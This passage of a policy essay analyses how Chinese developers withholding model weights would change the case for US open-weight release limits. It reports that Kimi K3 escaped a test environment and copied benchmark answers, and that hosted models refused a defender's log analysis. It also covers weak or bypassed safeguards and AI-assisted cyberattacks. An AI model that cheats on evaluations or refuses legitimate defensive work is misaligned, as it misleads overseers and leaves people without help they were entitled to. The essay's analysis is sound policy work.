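OpenAI had two separate reasons for thinking the release of gpt-oss was safe enough. The first was that fine-tuned gpt-oss performed worse overall than o3, which was below the level OpenAI calls "High", where a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. That would have been true whatever Chinese developers did. The second reason, that comparable weights were already available, depended on three Chinese releases.

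If Chinese labs had stopped releasing new models, the effect on the comparison would have depended on when they stopped. If they had stopped the week before OpenAI's release, nothing in the table would change, because all three models would still have been downloadable. If they had stopped after R1-0528, the table would lose Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, including the one that equalled gpt-oss on tacit knowledge. The SecureBio tests already left out these two models, which were released after that analysis was finished, so nobody knows whether either would have closed the gap of 3 to 5 points.

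Closure would have a larger effect on the assessment of the next American model. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at that time, though only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. Without closure, a successor to gpt-oss would be compared with Kimi K2 Thinking and whatever followed it. Under closure, the same successor with the same scores would be compared with models from mid-2025, so it would look like a much bigger step and its measured marginal risk would be higher.

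Wallace and colleagues did not give the Chinese models the hostile fine-tuning that they gave gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what people could already do and overstated the gap. They also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring downloadable models to a dangerous level. If OpenAI can justify a release by pointing to Kimi, Moonshot can justify the next by pointing to gpt-oss, and the baseline rises each time. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, they would no longer raise the baseline, but American developers could still raise it among themselves.

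### Harm prevented as a rate times a delay

A simple formula puts the two quantities together:

harm prevented = *r* × *T*

Here *r* is the harm the American weights would add each month they were available, beyond what people could do with the next best alternative. *T* is the number of months until comparable weights are available elsewhere, or zero if they already are.

Suppose *r* is one unit of harm per month. The other inputs below are also illustrative. Four months is the low end of AISI's estimate of the cyber lag, while the 12 months and the 30% are not based on any measurement.

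| Situation | Delay in months | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers keep releasing | 4 | 4 units |
| Chinese developers stop | 12 | 12 units |
| They intend to stop, with a 30% chance that closure fails | 9.6 | 9.6 units |

The last figure is an average weighted by probability: 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 12 = 9.6. Even an unreliable closure makes the limit 2.4 times as useful as it is while Chinese developers release. But closure changes only *T*. If the American model adds almost no harm per month, a limit prevents almost no harm even over 12 months, so closure gives readers who thought limits pointless for that reason no cause to reconsider.

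A single developer can end the closure by publishing. If five leading developers each had a 10% chance of publishing anyway, and decided independently, the chance of at least one publishing would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and the expected delay would fall to 8.7 months. A binding state rule would make their decisions less independent and closure more reliable. Commercial reasons for withholding differ from company to company, so closure that depends on them is more likely to fail.

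The rate *r* is also unlikely to stay constant. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best systems can find and fix weaknesses. If their work cut the monthly harm by 10% each month, a delay of 4 months would prevent about 3.4 units of harm and a delay of 12 months about 7.2. Closure would then roughly double the value of a limit instead of tripling it. Attackers also get better at using models, which raises *r*. Defenders use open weights too, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, and *r* is net of that benefit. It could therefore be negative for some models, in which case a longer delay would do more damage.

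### When the American model trails

For most American open-weight models in 2026, *T* was probably zero. If a federal rule had blocked OpenAI from releasing a successor to gpt-oss-120b that scored halfway between that model and Kimi K2.6 on Epoch AI's index, anyone who wanted that level of general ability could have downloaded Kimi instead. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. The committee was concerned about dependence on Chinese technology, and its finding described the market and did not address dangerous abilities. But if the finding is correct, a limit on existing American models would hold back very little.

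Closure doesn't change this immediately, since the published Chinese weights remain available. Suppose American open models are six months behind when Chinese developers stop releasing weights. For the next six months a limit still prevents nothing, because each new American model only reaches a level that people can already download. The limit starts to matter when an American developer is ready to publish something better than the last Chinese release.

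A limit also prevents nothing for models well ahead of every open one, such as the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, unless their developers, who now keep the weights private, later decide to release them. A limit has an effect only on a model that is better than every downloadable alternative and that its developer would otherwise release. Because Chinese developers publish regularly, few models are likely to meet both conditions when compared on general ability.

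A model can also be ahead in one dangerous field and behind in most others. In OpenAI's study, gpt-oss was roughly level with the Chinese models on several biology tests and clearly better at troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols. Because Tencent and Moonshot cut their models' cyber skills in November, an American model of middling general ability might become the best one available for cyberattacks. *T* would then be positive for cyberattacks but stay at zero for everything else.

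### What attackers have done with Chinese models

The value of *r* depends on what people do with the weights, and by late 2026 there was some evidence of this. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October that a China-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The attacks took place over 11 days from 17 October, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), and the targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers operated inside nine of the organisations.

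The group used ARTEX, an open-source framework that gives a language model a command line, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek. The methods were familiar, and a human stepped in at decision points. In the operation against a Greek government body, the operator supplied old authentication keys, which the agent used to forge an administrator's access. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike, which expects such tools to let small teams scale up intrusions across many targets at once.

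None of this measures how much DeepSeek added. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the framework's documentation suggests it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Vapor Panda also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike couldn't identify. The security firm Deepwatch describes another campaign in which suspected Chinese state operators used DeepSeek V4 Pro for reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out commands. In Kapoor and colleagues' terms, these cases establish a threat, and the marginal risk would be the difference between what the attackers did with DeepSeek and what they would have managed with the next best model.

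Other reports have the same gap. The Taiwanese firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to OODA Loop's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*. A before-and-after count can't separate the effect of AI from a decision to attack more often, and TeamT5 could not always identify the model. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking operator whose agent went after 460 targets largely without human help. It obtained authentication cookies from three systems, a success rate below 1%, though each attempt presumably took little effort.

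CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt touched on politically sensitive topics. The insecure code harms DeepSeek's own users, so the finding is a reason to restrict the use of Chinese models but has no bearing on what American developers should publish.

### How weak the safeguards are

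When UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking simulated networks. The institutes gave it 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. In the simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached between steps 28 and 29.

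The institutes tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. The public gets versions with those safeguards on, so an attacker choosing between K3 and a hosted American model would find a smaller difference than the scores suggest. For some tasks, K3 might be more useful because it doesn't refuse. But the full difference matters for a release limit, because if an American developer published the weights of an equally capable model, attackers could run it without the provider's safeguards.

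GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap in August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. It refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical. Anthropic said in September that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, close to the 14% for Anthropic's own restricted Mythos model, and that fairly simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the subject, but Irregular's result on refusals fits the broader pattern.

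Another Kimi K3 incident in the same debate is weaker evidence than it sounds. Ding and Anderson wrote that K3 had broken out of an AISI testing environment. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* gives more detail, reporting that the American company Frontier Security ran the test using AISI's benchmark software. The company had blocked incoming but not outgoing connections, so K3 went online, found the answers and copied them, without attacking anyone. The incident shows that the model will cheat on a test, which is a different problem from helping a criminal.

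### Available to whom?

The delay *T* differs between groups, and closure hardly changes it for the Chinese state. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Beijing can stop companies from publishing weights, through the law or otherwise. A government with that much power over its developers can presumably also obtain their unpublished models. For the Chinese military or security services, the alternative to an American model is therefore the best model in China, published or not. An American limit keeps something from them only if the American model is better, whether the Chinese frontier is open or closed. Vapor Panda probably belongs to this group, so its attacks are poor evidence of what closure would achieve.

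Criminals and other non-state groups would lose more if Chinese developers withheld their weights. Google's threat researchers told iTnews that extortion crews had used ARTEX since late August, and CrowdStrike thought that an individual in China was probably behind a series of attacks on South Korean financial institutions. Such people can't demand access to an unpublished model. But published weights alone don't let them run the largest models, because doing so at full capacity can take millions of dollars in hardware, as Webster notes. Many would instead rent access from a company that hosts the model. Any number of companies can host a published model, so an attacker can look for a careless one. If the developer withholds the weights, the attacker must go through the developer or a host it has approved, and either can keep records and close accounts.

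Users in third countries would be affected more by lost benefits than by lost means of attack. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models research papers use and found that open-weight adoption rose in every group, but was consistently higher among China-linked authors and highest at institutions in China. Much of the use was of Alibaba's Qwen, so if Alibaba stopped releasing Qwen's weights, Chinese laboratories might be affected more than foreign ones. The study covers only research papers, however, and provides little evidence about companies in Jakarta or São Paulo that run Qwen on their own machines.

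Third countries also have intelligence services and well-funded private hacking firms. These organisations can pay for the hardware, but most have no domestic developer near the frontier. As long as Chinese developers publish their weights, a US limit barely affects them. If both countries withheld their best weights, they would have to wait for a developer elsewhere to release some, or use a service whose owner could watch them. On this reasoning, Chinese closure would add more to the effect of a US limit on these organisations than on other attackers, although most publicly known misuse cases involve Chinese operators.

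### What could replace the missing Chinese weights

Premise 2 assumes that people can't easily make up for missing Chinese releases. They have several ways to try, beginning with the models they already have.

Further training can improve old weights, but OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment suggests a limit. In biology, hostile fine-tuning raised scores substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and learned to use a browser. In cybersecurity, it barely changed scores, and no other method that Wallace and colleagues tried added more than four percentage points. The model failed for general reasons, such as managing time poorly and giving up too early, which narrow training did not fix. The experiment tested only one model, in 2025, but OpenAI used its best internal methods, so an ordinary criminal group would be unlikely to do better.

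Models may achieve more with better software around them. In November the Israeli company A Security tested models in its own system of four attacking agents, on web applications with deliberately planted vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. DeepSeek cost $0.81 for each confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. The test was small, with three runs per model, and the costs covered only part of the system. Still, a Chinese closure in 2027 would come too late to stop people from using open models to find flaws in ordinary web applications, because they have already downloaded models that do this well. A US limit could hold back only the harder work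 that Kimi K3 could not do, such as taking full control of a modern browser.

Other developers could also supply new weights, most obviously Mistral in France and Nvidia, Meta and Thinking Machines in the United States. A US limit that covered all American developers would stop the American ones too, so they could fill the gap only if the limit exempted them or set its threshold above their models. If the Chinese frontier closes, the delay from a general limit therefore depends on Mistral and any other foreign developer that catches up. Entering the field used to be fairly cheap. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models at about $6 million, at 2024 prices for rented chips. Those models were much smaller than Kimi K3, so the figure is a better guide to how quickly others could match old weights than to how quickly they could replace the best ones.

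Theft is harder to estimate. CrowdStrike's 2026 report on the technology sector names five China-linked groups that targeted it more than any other industry, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*. One of them, Murky Panda, tried common passwords against more than 340 organisations, mostly American. This is evidence of attempts on technology companies in general, not that anyone has taken a frontier model's weights. A successful spy would also have good reasons to keep the weights secret, in which case *T* would fall to zero for the thief and stay the same for everyone else. A public leak would instead give everyone access. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's attempt to restrict who could use its first LLaMA model, in March 2023, as a demonstration of how hard such restrictions are to enforce.

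The White House has accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and Business Standard reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the government to consider restricting open releases that depend on distillation. But distillation only gives the copier a better model. If Moonshot distilled an American model and kept the result on its own servers, nobody else could download it. Distillation could offset Chinese developers' decision to close their models only if the copier were willing to publish its weights. That copier would perhaps be a developer outside China that distilled a model offered by a Chinese service.

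Copying may also transfer some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness at cyberattacks. This would make sense if hosted American models refuse to demonstrate advanced exploits, since a student model can learn only from the outputs its developer collects. This explanation is a conjecture, and GLM-5.3's stronger results a month later suggest that Chinese developers can close much of the gap by some means.

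The most serious objection is that closed Chinese models would still be available to anyone with an account. Beijing's draft rules do not cover API access, and demand for it is high. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week after its October release. Because ARTEX works with any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface, Vapor Panda could have run its campaign as easily on a hosted DeepSeek model as on a downloaded one. The institutes published their first results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, so the version that helped with the attacks was probably hosted.

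How much harder a hosted model is to misuse than a downloaded one depends on how its provider uses its control over access. If a Chinese company screened requests and shut down abusive accounts, its hosted model would be much harder to misuse than one with published weights. If the company ignored misuse that harmed people abroad, attackers would lose privacy and the freedom to fine-tune, but could continue their work. The *T* of 12 months in the example assumes the first kind of provider. With the second kind, many attackers could use a comparable model as soon as it went on sale, and a US limit would prevent little more than it does now.

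## The argument that US limits only cede ground to China

Opponents of release limits usually argue that limits are both ineffective and harmful. Attackers get the capability from China anyway, they say, while the United States loses users, technical standards and influence to Chinese companies. A closed Chinese frontier would weaken some parts of this ceding-ground argument but not others.

### The argument in its holders' terms

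The argument starts from the history of open-source software. Anyone can read, change and reuse its code, which now supports most of the internet and many US military systems. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from a group of companies dated 24 July, predicts that AI will develop in a similar way. It argues that American leadership depends less on having the best model than on whether factories, hospitals and schools build on models they can afford and control.

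If American developers can't publish good weights, companies and governments will build on Qwen or Kimi. Switching will then get more expensive over time, as they accumulate adapted versions, software tools and engineers trained to use the model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares this to the spread of Huawei's telecom equipment, which Chinese state credit helped to finance. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, then had to add another $3 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years. Opponents of limits add that the country would risk such a dependence without gaining any security, because attackers could download the Chinese model.

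Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* applied this reasoning in late 2024 to the ENFORCE Act, a federal bill that could have effectively stopped American developers from publishing weights. The article predicted that such limits would give adversaries much of the global AI market. A venture investor made the case again in July 2026 in Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, arguing that open models near the frontier will exist whatever the US government does, so Americans can only choose whether to help shape them or leave that to others.

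Many objections to limits are older than the worry about Chinese weights. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A coalition letter from the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) said the bill would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li predicted a "death knell" for academic AI, since students learn by studying open-weight models (quoted in CalChamber, 2024). Mozilla (2024), writing with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, feared the bill would harm the open-source community. OpenAI repeated a congresswoman's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California.

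Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that amendments had limited key duties to models "controlled by the developer", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). None of these objections depends on what Chinese developers publish, and all were made months before DeepSeek released R1.

Put together, the ceding-ground argument contains six claims:

1. A US limit fails to deny dangerous capabilities to anyone.
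2. Users who would have chosen American models move to Chinese ones.
3. China gains influence over technical standards and infrastructure.
4. American researchers and start-ups lose models to build on.
5. Market power concentrates in a few companies with closed models.
6. Outsiders find it harder to inspect the models that society relies on.

### Who signed the July letter, and what they stand to gain

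Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicised the letter in his first post on X. According to Foundation Capital, 25 companies signed at first, and OpenAI and Google joined the next day. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, Meta, Palantir, SpaceX and the French developer Mistral. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which had worried about SB 1047 two years before, also signed, but Anthropic did not.

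The signatories never mention China, though they warn against "premature restrictions" that could "drive innovation overseas". The rest of the letter is about access, competition, customers' control and security. They published it amid reports that the Trump administration might restrict Chinese models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting on the options, which included sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese developers and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. The administration backed off after the industry protested. The July dispute was mainly about using Chinese models, so evidence from it applies only partly to a limit on American releases.

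Most of the signatories gain when good models are cheap. Foundation Capital, which invests in start-ups that buy AI, notes that the model is the product for a few frontier labs and a cost or component for nearly everyone else. Nvidia sells chips to people who run downloaded models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that Nvidia may need those customers more as OpenAI and Anthropic build their own chips. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their services. Replit, a coding platform, builds on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini that he would welcome price pressure from Chinese ones.

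OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite interest, because cheap Chinese models push down their prices while both companies plan to go public. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two companies were raising alarms about Chinese open models and lobbying to make competitors such as Meta submit to government reviews. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that an OpenAI executive warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. Yet OpenAI signed the letter, and its spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was not an argument against openness but showed the need for a national framework (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

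Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, on subjects including export controls and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies wanting to protect the company from competition. In his statement for Anthropic, he writes that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that stopping American businesses from using them would do nothing about attackers. He supports chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A developer could still publish any model that passed the tests, so Foundation Capital overstates the effect of these demands when it describes them as close to a ban. But tests too strict for any capable open model to pass would work as a release limit.

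A company may use an argument or reject it depending on whose product is at stake. According to The Next Web, when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic called the order disproportionate because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same capability. What people concede against their own interest is better evidence. The letter's signatories, many of whom profit from open weights, concede that developers lose control of the weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei, whose company competes with open models, concedes that they widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses.

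### Denying the capability

The claim that US limits don't keep anything from anyone depends on foreign labs releasing their models. Foundation Capital argues that the United States can't stop Chinese labs from publishing. If those labs chose to stop, a US limit would delay attackers for longer, as the earlier calculation showed.

Anthropic's complaint about the June order shows why foreign open weights matter more here than other alternatives. If GPT-5.5 had the same capability as Fable, the Commerce Department could have extended its order to GPT-5.5. It had no such power over Kimi K3, least of all over copies on private machines abroad. A closed Chinese frontier would severely weaken this claim but not defeat it, because older weights and tolerant Chinese hosts would still help some attackers.

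### Why users choose Chinese weights

Chinese models gained their large share of users without any US release limit. American companies mostly kept their best models private by choice because, as Foundation Capital points out, a lab that spends billions on a model and then publishes it lets every other host sell the same model. Washington had barely restricted US labs from releasing competitive open models, although CEPA, a think tank, writes that the United States cannot go on restricting them. A limit can drive users away only if it stops a release that would otherwise have happened and that those users would have chosen.

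Closure would soon end the appeal of Chinese weights for users who want the most capable downloadable model, but the evidence suggests that many users care more about price and control. Senator Tom Cotton (2026), who favours tighter rules on Chinese models, told the Commerce Secretary that customers looking for savings and flexibility treat them as a "good enough" alternative to closed American ones. He mentions Airbnb's chatbot, which uses Qwen, and a coding agent from Cursor based on Kimi. He also cites an estimate, from Luong's paper, that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That estimate might include start-ups that use Qwen for only one minor task, so it is weak evidence of dependence.

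Price matters especially to young companies that resell AI in some form. Foundation Capital compares a start-up that keeps 80 cents of each dollar of revenue after direct costs with one that keeps 45 cents because it pays so much to run its models. The second company has little more than half as much to spend on engineers and sales. Foundation Capital also argues that as models just behind the frontier improve, fewer tasks need the best model.

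Control matters more to governments and to companies that fear losing access. Sharma reports that Malaysia has described Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control". A group of senators complained in a letter to cabinet members and White House officials (U.S. Senate, 2026) that the administration's unpredictable approach to AI was giving customers more reason to adopt Chinese open weights. Customers who lost access to Fable in June had already seen that a hosted model can become unavailable.

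Capability also matters. Foundation Capital says the excitement over Kimi K3 was about performance, not cost, and Sharma reports that Moonshot's revenue from paid API access tripled after the launch. It is hard to tell from usage data why customers choose the leading Chinese models, because those models have been cheap, downloadable and close to the frontier all at once. Alibaba's newest Qwen flagship, launched in November without weights, offers a better test. If foreign customers adopt it as readily as its downloadable predecessors, they probably cared more about price or performance than about having the weights.

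If price and control matter most to users, a closed Chinese frontier would affect them slowly, since the weights they already have would remain good enough for routine work. But the same evidence weakens the claim that US limits drive users away, because people who don't need the most capable models would lose little from a limit that covered only those. The claim is much stronger against a limit broad enough to cover ordinary models, whether or not Chinese developers publish their weights.

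### When Chinese models are closed but cheap

Closure would leave Chinese companies in the market. Beijing's draft rules do not restrict hosted access, so Alibaba could keep Qwen's weights private and still win foreign customers from American companies by selling access to the model for less than OpenAI charges for its own.

Customers who mainly want a low price might well accept. People who use Kimi through OpenRouter already rely on someone else's servers, so they can evidently manage without the weights. But the price is low partly because any company can host a published model, and the hosts compete. If Alibaba were the only seller, it could charge more, though it would still have to undercut American companies.

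Customers who want control would gain little by choosing a closed Chinese model over a closed American one. Many Western companies would avoid it because their data would pass through servers that a Chinese developer or its partners controlled. Foundation Capital notes that procurement rules, distrust and regulation already shut Chinese labs out of most sales to large Western companies, and that open weights are one of their few routes to customers abroad. Without that route, hosted Chinese models would probably do best where Chinese cloud companies already operate and buyers worry less about Beijing. Egypt, where Huawei has opened a cloud region, may be one example.

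An invented example illustrates what remains of the claim. Of 100 foreign companies, 60 want the lowest price and 40 need to run a model on their own machines. Without a US limit, American open models would win half of each group, or 50 companies in total.

| Situation | Price-seekers lost to new Chinese models | Companies needing weights lost to new Chinese models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limit, Chinese developers publish | 30 | 20 | 50 |
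| US limit, Chinese developers offer only hosted access | up to 30 | 0 | up to 30 |

If Chinese developers stop releasing frontier weights, the 20 companies that need weights don't return to American suppliers. They keep using an older model, perhaps a Chinese one, or look for a developer elsewhere that still releases weights.

The figure of 30 is a maximum because OpenAI and Google could still compete for those customers under a release limit by cutting the price of hosted access. A company that leaves a hosted GPT model for a cheaper hosted Qwen is switching because of price, and its decision has little to do with US rules on publishing weights. The limit causes the loss only if the customer would have stayed with an American open model that competing hosts offered at low prices.

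If China's frontier models were closed, the claim that US limits cede users to China would still be partly true. A closed Chinese company could still win price-sensitive customers, but it could no longer offer the independence that drew many governments and businesses to its open weights.

### Standards and infrastructure

Chinese influence might survive even if downloads fell. Sharma attributes most of it to the chips, data centres, cloud services and trained people needed to run even a downloaded model, all of which Chinese companies provide. Alibaba gives Qwen away to bring customers to Alibaba Cloud. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running on their hardware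 the day it came out. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan.

China also built its position in telecoms by selling equipment rather than giving it away. The equipment was expensive, but the Chinese state attracted buyers with cheap credit. In 2006 the telecom company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in this financing to build a national network. Ethiopia later became so dependent on ZTE that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power. Chinese companies could sell hosted models, data centres and chips on similar terms, so this part of the ceding-ground argument doesn't depend on their publishing weights.

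Free weights do make such deals easier to start, but the dependence they have created so far is shallow. Sharma writes that a ministry able to retrain on an American model next quarter has not yet committed to a supplier. Engineers can move a Chinese model to American chips in days, and the developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately mix American and Chinese bases. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* cautions against treating open models as the main source of national power, since governments also have trade, investment, alliances and cultural diplomacy.

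Sharma thinks adopters depend less on the weights they have than on the next release. If Beijing withheld that release, it would exploit this dependence but also give every foreign government a reason to end it. Governments that had built on Qwen could keep using an ageing model, pay for hosted access or switch. How much China lost would depend partly on whether the United States had left them an open model to switch to. If it hadn't, they might have to choose between Chinese and American hosted services, when both countries had shown that they could withdraw access. Closure therefore does less to weaken the claim that US limits cede influence to China than to weaken the claim that they deny nothing.

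### Research, competition and inspection at home

Domestic researchers and small companies use open weights because they can't afford to train large models themselves. Just Security counts at least 100,000 models built on Meta's Llama series. It adds that closed labs with large computing resources have made most of the advances at the frontier, so open weights probably help people adapt models more than invent better ones. A US limit would deny these users the weights of future American models whether or not Chinese developers published theirs.

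Chinese weights reduce that loss while they remain available. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Nearly 200 start-ups sent a similar warning to the Trump administration through a new group, the Little Tech Association, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. One member, Suhail Doshi, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" if Washington blocked Chinese models. A closed Chinese frontier would harm start-ups less than such a ban, because they could keep the weights they already had, but they would depend more on new American ones.

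The claim about market power is similar. Doshi expected founders without Chinese models to end up paying Anthropic, and the Trump adviser David Sacks has said that scrutiny of open weights could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules meant for safety protect the largest companies. Under a US limit, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others would still compete to sell hosted models, and smaller developers could keep publishing the weights of less capable models if the limit allowed it. But any hosted provider can raise its prices or turn a customer away, and a company running its own copy of a model faces neither risk, no matter who trained the model.

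For inspection, Chinese weights are a poor substitute for American ones even when they are available. Someone who wants to know whether a particular American model has a dangerous flaw learns little from studying Kimi. The July letter's signatories compare open weights with open-source software, in which many programmers look for faults. The comparison is imperfect, because a programmer can read source code but nobody can read billions of weights in that way. Foundation Capital, which favours openness, accepts that weights reveal neither the training data nor the methods. Cotton warns that developers may hide backdoors in Chinese models and that audits offer limited assurance.

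Outsiders can test downloaded weights without the developer's permission, for example to see how easily fine-tuning removes the safeguards. They would lose that ability for any American model whose weights a US limit kept from release. Just Security suggests external audits and access for vetted researchers, which would replace some of this testing.

The signatories also claim that open models help defenders. According to Foundation Capital, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model during its breach because hosted American ones blocked analysis of logs that contained real attack commands. Amodei doubts that wide access generally helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that an attacker could use a sufficiently capable model to make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while defences would take years even in the best case. The balance between attack and defence probably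 varies by field, but it does not depend on whether the weights are Chinese or American in either cybersecurity or biology.

The six claims are also in tension with each other. If Kimi is good enough that withholding an American model achieves nothing, most American start-ups and researchers can use Kimi too, so the limit does them little harm. If Chinese developers stop publishing, the limit begins to deny attackers something but also does those start-ups and researchers much more harm. Opponents can't claim both that the limit is completely futile and that it does its full domestic harm, except on behalf of those who can't use Chinese substitutes. These include the Pentagon, which Congress ordered to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems, and researchers who need to study American models.

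### How much of the argument closure removes

A closed Chinese frontier would remove most of the claim that limits deny nothing, and roughly the part of the claim about users that concerns control. How much it would weaken the claim about Chinese influence depends on cloud services and credit. The claims about research, competition and inspection would survive, and the first two would probably matter more. Opponents of limits who relied on the existence of Kimi and Qwen would need a new argument. The objection raised against SB 1047 in 2024 on behalf of students and small developers could still be made unchanged.

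Closure therefore strengthens the case for a limit only if it adds more to the harm prevented than to the losses of American users. In the earlier illustration, closure raised the harm that a limit prevents from 4 units to 12. Suppose that American users lose 3 units from the limit while Chinese substitutes are available, so that its net benefit is 1 unit. If closure raises their loss to 8 units, the net benefit grows to 4. If it raises their loss to 15, the limit does 3 units more harm than good, even though it prevents more harm than before. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real losses on the same scale as the harm prevented.

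Fully rebutting the ceding-ground argument would not be a reason to adopt a limit, because a harmless American model doesn't become dangerous when Chinese labs stop releasing weights. In 2024 the House Science Committee Democrats opposed SB 1047 partly because they saw too little evidence to justify such a restrictive law. That evidence has to come from tests of what the American model can do and from what attackers do with similar models, not from news that Alibaba or Moonshot has stopped publishing.

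## Chinese closure as a reason for more American open weights

If Alibaba and Moonshot stopped publishing weights, everyone who runs Chinese models on their own machines would have to get new models elsewhere. Someone could accept that Chinese closure would remove comparable alternatives to American open weights and conclude that American developers should publish more.

An American open-weight release would arguably matter more if Chinese developers stopped releasing theirs. They now publish a strong model every month or two, so most people who choose an American model would otherwise have run something nearly as good. If they stopped, the same American release could be the best new model anyone can download. It would be a bigger improvement over people's next-best choice, more people would adopt it, and its developer would have more influence over the tools and formats built around open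 models.

Advocates of American open weights have mostly argued from the premise that Chinese open weights are plentiful. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that safer American open-weight models should be a national priority because the country will otherwise cede the field to China. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), published the week after Beijing proposed its export rules, starts from the premise that Chinese labs are the global default. The vacant-supply inference assumes instead that Chinese weights are scarce, so supporters can keep the same policy whatever Beijing does. Closure would still make American developers' job easier, because a new model would have to beat an ageing Kimi instead of the latest one.

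### How three American companies use Chinese weights

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released the results on 20 November 2026. According to the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), they also asked whether American strategy leaves companies to choose between expensive or proprietary US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. They found that the United States lacks a competitive open alternative, so companies still face that choice.

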